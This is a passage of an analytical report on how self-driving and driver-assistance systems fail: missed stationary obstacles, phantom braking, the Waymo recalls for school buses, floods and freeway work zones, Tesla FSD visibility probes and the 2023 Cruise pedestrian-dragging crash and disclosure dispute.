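A fixed barrier poses the same problem for radar. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on US 101 in Mountain View, California, and into the paved triangle where an exit lane splits off. The system had not registered the barrier at the end of the triangle. With no slower vehicle ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph, as it does on an empty road. The car hit the barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The NTSB concluded that the vision software had probably failed to keep track of the correct lane, and that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect that kind of barrier.

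These crashes have continued. NHTSA is investigating comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). When the NTSB published its Ford findings, the agency also had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to Shepardson.

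### Chains, gates and a telephone pole

Lidar can detect stationary objects, and it can measure a surface without identifying what it belongs to. It is worse at detecting thin objects because its beams are spaced apart. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, for example, the gap between them is about 10 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres, and a chain two centimetres thick would fall between them on most sweeps. The gaps shrink as the car approaches, but the chain may still produce only a few scattered returns. Rain, dust and exhaust can produce similar returns, and software that braked for all of them would brake constantly.

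In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 robotaxis because the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had counted 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, all at low speed and without injuries. Gaps in the lidar data are a plausible cause of the collisions with chains, but Waymo's public description of the defect doesn't establish this, and a collision with a solid gate would need a different explanation.

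An earlier Waymo recall shows that a self-driving car can detect an ordinary object and still hit it. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. Waymo then recalled all 672 of its driverless cars. It told NHTSA that its software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, and that the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. Without some such estimate, a car would stop for every plastic bag and overhanging twig, but a score that is too low can let it drive into a solid object it has detected.

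A Cruise robotaxi that rear-ended an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023 also had accurate measurements. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. Cummings explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the model rejected lidar data that had detected the bus correctly. More sensors would therefore not have helped.

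### Phantom braking

The opposite error is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard although nothing is in its way. It occurs in driver assistance and automated driving systems. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, according to IEEE Spectrum. That count doesn't measure how often phantom braking happens, and some complaints may involve real hazards that the driver didn't notice. Cummings calls the cause a mystery, although shadows and overpasses are often suspected.

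A phantom object can make a car brake needlessly and get hit from behind, or hesitate in the path of other traffic. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a traffic simulator. Simulated cars crossed a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path. In 8,695 runs the car's planning software received correct information, and in 9,661 the researchers corrupted the information in one of six ways before the software received it.

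Deleting real objects and adding objects that did not exist both significantly raised the odds of a collision, as did blind regions, delayed information and errors in the direction of objects. The sixth error, a linear drift in position, reduced the distance between vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. The experiment covers one kind of junction. Because the researchers chose the errors, it measures how much harm an error does when it happens, not how often real cars make it.

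### Moving the threshold

A detector usually gives each possible obstacle a score, and the car responds if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a detector scores 100,000 things, of which ten are stopped vehicles in the car's lane and the rest are harmless signs, bridges and shadows. The invented numbers below show what happens when engineers lower the threshold without changing the detector.

| Score needed to brake | Stopped vehicles detected | Stopped vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
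|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

At the lowest threshold the detector is right about 99 per cent of harmless objects and 90 per cent of dangerous ones, yet more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false. This happens because dangerous objects are so rare. If *p* is the share of objects that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless objects that set it off, then the share of alarms that are real is:

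*dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the bottom row, *p* is 0.0001, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, so only 0.9 per cent of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the detector could respond to only about one harmless object in 11,000.

Requiring two sensors to agree can be better than raising the threshold. If each sensor performs as in the bottom row and their errors are independent, together they would detect about 8 of the 10 stopped vehicles and raise only 10 false alarms. One sensor with a strict threshold detects 6 and raises the same number of false alarms. But the calculation doesn't hold when an object is difficult for both sensors, as the trailer at Williston was. Requiring agreement also doesn't help when one sensor rarely detects a type of object, because the other can't trigger the brakes alone.

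Designers can also set different thresholds for different responses. Ford's software needed less certainty to sound a warning than to brake, which is sensible because a false warning is only annoying. Engineers face this trade-off with any given detector, but a better detector improves the whole table.

Regulators face the same choice. A US rule issued in 2024 requires new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and to begin braking for one at up to about 90 mph, in daylight and darkness. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle to avoid collisions consistently at high speed and in low light, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. So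 the problem behind the Ford crashes remains unsolved in ordinary new cars, although these have fewer and cheaper sensors than a robotaxi.

### Scoring an input as unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection could make a car more cautious around objects unlike its training data. It scores how unfamiliar an input is, commonly in one of three ways.

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar object uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier gives each class a raw score and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, usually with a formula called softmax. The confidence for class *i*, with raw score *z*ᵢ, is *e* to the power *z*ᵢ, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. If the highest percentage is low, the software flags the object as unfamiliar.

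This fails because softmax only compares the classes with one another, so an object that fits no class well can still get a confident label if it fits one much better than the others. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, and gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for those classes. Its confidence in "vehicle" is 94 per cent. An odd object that matches all three badly might score −2, −5 and −6. The differences between the scores are the same, so the confidence is again 94 per cent.

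A second approach measures distance in feature space. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers that summarises its features. Engineers record where the training examples of each class lie and flag any new input that is far from all of them. This keeps the information that softmax discards, but it depends on the network having learned the right features. If the features that make an object strange never mattered in training, the network may place it among familiar ones.

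Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The networks should agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrained them all, and disagree elsewhere. However, networks trained on the same images may all miss the same things. Detectors trained only on the backs of vehicles, for example, could all have missed the truck at Williston, so there would have been no disagreement to serve as a warning.

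Each score also needs its own threshold, with the same trade-off as before. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, using 100 photographs that contained animals, unusual vehicles and other things missing from standard training sets. To catch 95 per cent of the pixels belonging to these objects, the softmax method also flagged about 72 per cent of the ordinary pixels. The distance and disagreement methods flagged 87 and 91 per cent. A network trained on extra images of unfamiliar objects flagged only 15 per cent, and later methods have improved on that. Such training seems to help more than a cleverer score, but the training objects may not resemble the ones a car will meet.

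A flag is useful only if the car responds to it, as the Tempe crash showed.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models could reduce the problem of fixed classes, because they learn from a huge range of images and text. Such a model may be able to name a sofa on a motorway even if no driving dataset contains one. But these models can give a fluent answer that the image barely supports.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They put 20,498 questions about 19,200 driving images to 12 models under 17 conditions. Some images were clean, others had faults such as bad weather or a failing camera, and in one condition the models got no image. The models often gave plausible answers even when the image was badly degraded or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge and hints in the question. A typical road usually has cars ahead,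 so a model can score well on a benchmark of typical roads by guessing that there are cars, while barely using the camera.

The experiment tested degraded images more than strange objects, and much stronger models have appeared since. Its results are still a good reason to include a condition with no image in any such test. Waymo's cars at least have lidar and radar measurements that do not depend on the model's answer.

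### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A camera can fail even when the object in front of it is familiar. Glare can saturate the sensor and erase part of the image, fog and dust reduce contrast, and darkness leaves less light to measure. A car that detected that its camera was impaired could warn its driver or slow down.

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. To compensate, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD recognises this deterioration soon enough.

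NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes and has since identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's records also included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the detection software, but its analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. There may have been more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made them hard to identify.

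On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its last investigative step, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). When it opened, the analysis covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026).

In the latest published step, a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility it cannot recognise. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but the document is not public. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not announced a finding that FSD is defective.

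## Hazards that were seen and handled wrongly: the Waymo recalls

The Waymo car that hit a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024 had detected the pole but given it a low damage score. Four other Waymo recalls involved a towed pickup truck, stopped school buses, a flooded road and freeway construction zones. In the first three cases, the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly, while at least six of the freeway incidents were failures to recognise the hazard.

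Waymo wrote the four recall filings itself, on a standard NHTSA form. In each, it left the field for the cause blank or marked it as not reported, so its explanations come from its descriptions of the defect and the events. The filings lack the kind of second-by-second data that the NTSB published on the Tempe crash.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, which is not allowed, and the pickup trailed at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that travel lane and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report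 24E-013* (2024).

Waymo attributed the collisions to path prediction. The rearmost wheels of the combination pointed well to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle instead of following in the tow truck's track, and the software could predict its motion wrongly. Waymo did not say what path the software had predicted. Towed vehicles usually swing into line behind the vehicle pulling them, and most vehicles travel in the direction they face. A prediction based on either pattern would have been wrong here. If the software predicted that the pickup would swing left behind the tow truck, for example, the planner would have chosen a path as if the lane were about to clear.

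Of the four cases, this is the closest to a true edge case. Tow trucks and pickups are common, but Waymo called this arrangement of them exceptionally rare. Two of its cars still hit the same pickup within minutes. Both ran the same software, so the second collision was much more likely than the rarity of the situation suggests. Two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently from each other, but cars that share a program tend to repeat its mistakes until engineers change it.

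Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It filed the recall on 16 February, after discussing the collisions with NHTSA five times. Autonomous Vehicle International explains that the repair was already complete by then and the notice served to inform the public. None of Waymo's later recalls concerns a towed vehicle. That is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the cars may rarely have encountered a vehicle towed in the same way again.

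### School buses and an older rule

A driver who stops for a school bus must generally stay stopped while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away along its left side. It passed the bus's crossing arm, close to students who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm.

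A car that steers around the corner of a bus has detected the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a conflict between two rules. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, which is useful when a bus is trying to pull out. That rule had existed for some time without causing the problem.

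Then Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. The new version, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case, also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October its engineers noticed that such cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

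Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour had caused no collisions and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians had worked throughout. It knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo also deserves credit for the speed of the repair. It owns the cars, so it could update all of them in 12 days, while an ordinary carmaker often has to wait for owners to bring their cars in. But 56 days passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and for most of that time cars with the fault were driving near children.

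### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times during the 2025–26 school year. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours. Waymo refused, saying its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

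On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the repair failed and that the public cannot see the total number of incidents.

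The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was longer. Suppose that all the earlier incidents fell in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and that NHTSA's count ran for another 27 weeks, to late May. At an unchanged weekly rate, 75 per cent of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only 60 per cent did, the weekly rate had halved, and the rate per mile had fallen further if the fleet was growing. The later incidents therefore show that the fix didn't end the violations, but not that it had no effect.

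Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation requires a witness or a camera. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation.

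Koopman counts two failed fixes and estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars broke school bus laws at ten times the rate of human drivers. He says Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers from the start. Settling this requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, as well as how many violations they committed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

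One of Koopman's readers objected that a car that is much safer overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. Waymo does report that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. But the objection is mainly about whether cities should allow robotaxis at all. Waymo could have kept nearly all of that safety benefit and still avoided school buses during the hours when children board, or put safety drivers in its Austin cars, as Koopman suggests.

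### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, and the car drove in at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, states that the defect could cause a car on a higher-speed road to slow down without stopping when it detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

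Waymo did not explain why the cars slowed instead of stopping. The defect was limited to faster roads, where a stopped car risks being hit from behind, so slowing may have been a compromise between that risk and the risk from the water. This works in shallow water, but in deep water a slow car can still lose control, which is the danger Waymo gave as the reason for the recall.

A simple calculation shows when stopping is better. Let *p* be the chance that the water is impassable, *L* the harm from driving into impassable water, and *c* the expected harm from stopping in the lane. If the harm from crossing shallow water is negligible, the car should stop whenever *pL* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 50 times *c*, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. The 50 is invented, but it illustrates why uncertainty about the depth isn't a good reason to continue. The Tempe crash involved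 a similar mistake, because Uber's software had a label for unknown objects but no cautious response to them.

Waymo had no software repair ready, so it narrowed the cars' operating limits on the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

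The narrower limits were not enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in San Antonio, Atlanta, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Such limits depend on predicting where water will collect, and heavy rain can flood a street before anyone has marked it as a risk.

### Freeway construction zones

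Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones that had been on the road authorities' schedules. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off lanes under construction. None of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

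Transport Topics describes all 13 as failures to recognise a construction zone, which matches Waymo's account of the six in Phoenix. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the seven in the Bay Area to the software failing to recognise the zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo did not say how many cars had each problem or name the other hazards. A closed lane usually has no traffic in it, so a planner that puts a lot of weight on keeping clear of other vehicles could rate it as the safest part of the road.

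After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The software remedy reached all of Waymo's driverless cars by 29 June. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that passengers could use freeways again from 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

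The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. The first eight presumably include what happened on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 (the date is from Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

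Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On 20 November, the company said it was still working on a remedy.

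It is hard to tell how much the June repair helped. The 13 entries in spring and the 11 incidents in autumn each fell within a period of less than six weeks, so the raw counts don't show a large improvement. But Waymo's cars may have driven many more freeway miles in October than in April, and the company has not published its freeway mileage for either period. The autumn count may also include closures of other kinds.

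### How sensible rules conflict

Each rule behind the school bus and Bay Area failures was reasonable on its own. A driver should not block a bus, and should keep away from hazards on a freeway. The cars failed when one of these aims outweighed a more important one.

Planning software commonly handles such choices by giving each possible action a cost for each aim it violates, and then choosing the action with the lowest total. Waymo has not published how its software weighs these rules, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that passing a stopped school bus costs 5 and holding up a priority vehicle costs 8. If *q* is the estimated chance that the car is holding one up, the two options are:

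- Waiting costs 8*q*.
- Passing the bus costs 5.

The car waits as long as *q* is below 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5 per cent. If an older prediction method puts *q* at 10 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.8 and the car stays where it is. If a new method puts *q* at 70 per cent in the same scene, the expected penalty is 5.6 and the car passes the bus, even though the two rules and their penalties have not changed. Engineers who tested either rule alone would have found nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when both apply and the estimate is high.

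Raising the penalty assigned to passing the bus to anything above 8 would fix this example, since *q* can't exceed 100 per cent. Waymo's remedy had a similar effect, because it stopped the car from putting clearing the way ahead of its duty to stay stopped.

An update exposed the school bus conflict, and a new setting probably exposed the freeway conflict. On city streets, a car can often slow down or stop while the software works out whether a lane is open. On a freeway, stopping is dangerous and the car has less time, so a ranking of hazards that works well in town may lead to a bad choice. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but it had only recently begun carrying the public on freeways.

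An absolute rule would avoid some of these conflicts and create others. A car that never moves while a school bus has its lights on may block an ambulance, and a car that always obeys traffic lights cannot follow a police officer who waves it through a red one. Software therefore needs limited exceptions to its rules.

Waymo's other recall of November 2026 concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

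### Why one repair may not cover the next failure

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. Thirty rules form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each may behave differently in rain, at night or at freeway speed. Most of these combinations are harmless, but a repair that puts the school bus rule above the priority-vehicle rule settles only one pair. It doesn't change how the software ranks a line of cones against a truck in the next lane.

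A repair can also fix only one of several causes of a failure. Waymo's school bus update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around stopped buses, which suggests that the rule conflict was not the only weakness. In one later passing in Austin, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, which no change to the ranking of rules would have prevented. On freeways, ranking construction zones higher helps only if the software recognises the zone or ramp closure.

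Updates can also introduce faults. Koopman asks whether the school bus violations were an old problem that Waymo had missed or a new one. If they were new, he argues, safe driving with earlier software did not predict how the updated cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing supports the view that the problem was new, at least for the fault it describes, which first appeared with the August release. The 100 million earlier miles are still useful evidence about the many behaviours the release left unchanged. Those are hard to identify in advance, since Waymo had changed a prediction method and the fault appeared in a rule about buses.

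Koopman also expects end-to-end machine learning to struggle in rare situations that have their own driving rules. Waymo's explanation doesn't clearly fit this, because it involves a goal that designers deliberately gave the car. The new prediction method may well have been a learned component, but Waymo did not say so.

Mack Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, is more optimistic about fixing such problems one at a time. He discusses a Waymo car that tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police weave across all lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed and stayed behind the patrol car. He argues that driving is partly social behaviour that no rulebook covers, and he expects companies to work through these problems "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience.

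The comparison with human learning is only partly convincing. Hogan handled his first road block correctly because he already knew what flashing police lights usually mean and could respond cautiously. Teaching cars about rolling road blocks would not necessarily make them respond cautiously to the next unfamiliar thing. Waymo's June update was a step towards such general caution, because it made a car slow down when it might be in a construction zone, even without certainty. But the autumn incidents happened after that update.

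As the fleet grows, the number of recalls can rise even while each car becomes safer. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 and 4,488 in November 2026.

### Changing the software or narrowing the limits

Waymo used both kinds of repair in these cases. The dates below come from its filings and from the later reports already described.

| Case | First known event | Operating limits narrowed | Software repair complete | Later events |
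|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | None reported | 12 January 2024 | No later recall for this fault |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo declined | 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | None in the May filing | Service suspended in four cities in May |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | April and 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |

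Restricting self-driving cars is faster than repairing their software. Waymo could restrict its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood because it did not first need to know why the software drove into the water. To repair the software, engineers have to find the cause, write a correction and test that it does not break something else, but only a repair can restore full service to passengers.

How well a restriction works depends on how well the company can predict where or when the hazard will occur. Closed freeway lanes are easy to avoid because freeways are fixed on a map and the company can keep its cars off them. Floods are harder to predict. A badly towed pickup can appear on any street at any time, so Waymo could hardly have excluded that hazard without stopping the service.

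School buses run at known hours, and some districts publish their positions online, so Waymo could have avoided much of that risk. It refused to do so in Austin because it trusted a software fix that was only weeks old. It has now chosen to avoid the risk of closed freeway lanes. California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and the company has also kept its cars off freeways in other states.

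## What the car does when it is unsure: stopping, pulling over and asking a person

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways because it knew where they had been making mistakes. A company can't do that for a hazard nobody has anticipated, so a self-driving car also needs a safe fallback for when its software can't handle the scene. It can stop where it is, pull over, or ask a person in an operations centre. Test cars and driver-assistance systems can also rely on the person in the driver's seat. Each of these fallbacks has failed in at least one well-documented case.

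### How a safe stop works

Engineers call a safe stop a "minimal risk condition", a term that overstates how safe the stop is. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the engineering standard requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if a lower-risk state is available.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, sorted its cars' malfunctions into five levels:

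1. With a harmless fault, the car kept working until the end of the day.
2. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returned for repair.
3. With a fault that put its driving ability at risk, it pulled over at the side of the road.
4. With part of its main driving system lost, it slowed gradually while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions.
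5. With the whole main system lost, it stopped quickly in its lane.

Pulling over usually leaves a car in a better place than stopping in traffic, but it requires more of the software. The car has to detect what is around it, predict what will move and steer a new path. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. A car should therefore pull over only if it has reliable information about its surroundings, which it may lack immediately after a collision.

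### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

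Cruise (2024) published two investigations that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash itself. Koopman combined their timelines. The main events were:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph. |
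| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. It has accelerated to about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
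| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the wheel speeds and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

She survived with severe injuries.

### Why the car pulled over

After a frontal collision, Cruise's software would bring the car to an emergency stop and keep it there. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, the car would pull over in the outermost lane.

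The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before it. But the tracking had begun to fail within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. When the Cruise car reached her, she was too close for its lidar sensors to see her clearly, and they could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The recorded position put her beside the car, so the software registered a side impact.

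Labels mattered less in the San Francisco crash than in Tempe. When choosing its response to a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, even if it had no label for the object. Uber's software had no such default. Cruise's default didn't help in San Francisco because the response also depended on the object's position, which the software misjudged.

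The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move, but the map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The car eventually stopped because of another misreading. The pedestrian's body was holding back the car, and when one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, the software treated this as a malfunction. Without that mistake, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

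In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might still have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have stopped short of her if the software had requested braking when she landed in the car's lane, 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so software that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would have had about 2.1 seconds to spare. The public version omits much of Exponent's analysis, which may explain the difference, but the published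 figures support Koopman's view that the car could have avoided her.

A human driver probably would have hit her. Exponent cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds. Human response time is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a human driver was to blame. But Koopman notes that the industry often bases its safety case on superior sensors and very fast reactions, and this car had recorded the Nissan's collision on camera.

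Koopman also criticises the car's approach to the crosswalk. The car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She did leave the lane in time, as predicted, but accelerating left the car less time to respond to a surprise.

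The analyses also explain the dragging differently. Exponent identifies the false side impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until a remote assistant had checked the scene, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends the same precaution. Koopman's explanation is more useful to designers because a rule to stay still after hitting a possible person would work whatever had confused the software, while correcting the side-impact error would only prevent a repeat of this particular sequence. Exponent itself accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

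Exponent was working for Cruise and, according to Stanford CIS (2024), is known for working with defendants. Koopman relied on the two commissioned reports and had no separate data. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### What Cruise disclosed

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. That day the company briefed NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and city officials. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a full 45-second video in these briefings, leaving it to "speak for itself" and expecting officials to ask about the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise showed journalists a shorter clip that left out the dragging, and its first two written reports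 to NHTSA did not mention it.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators, so its finding about intent deserves less weight than its record of who knew what.

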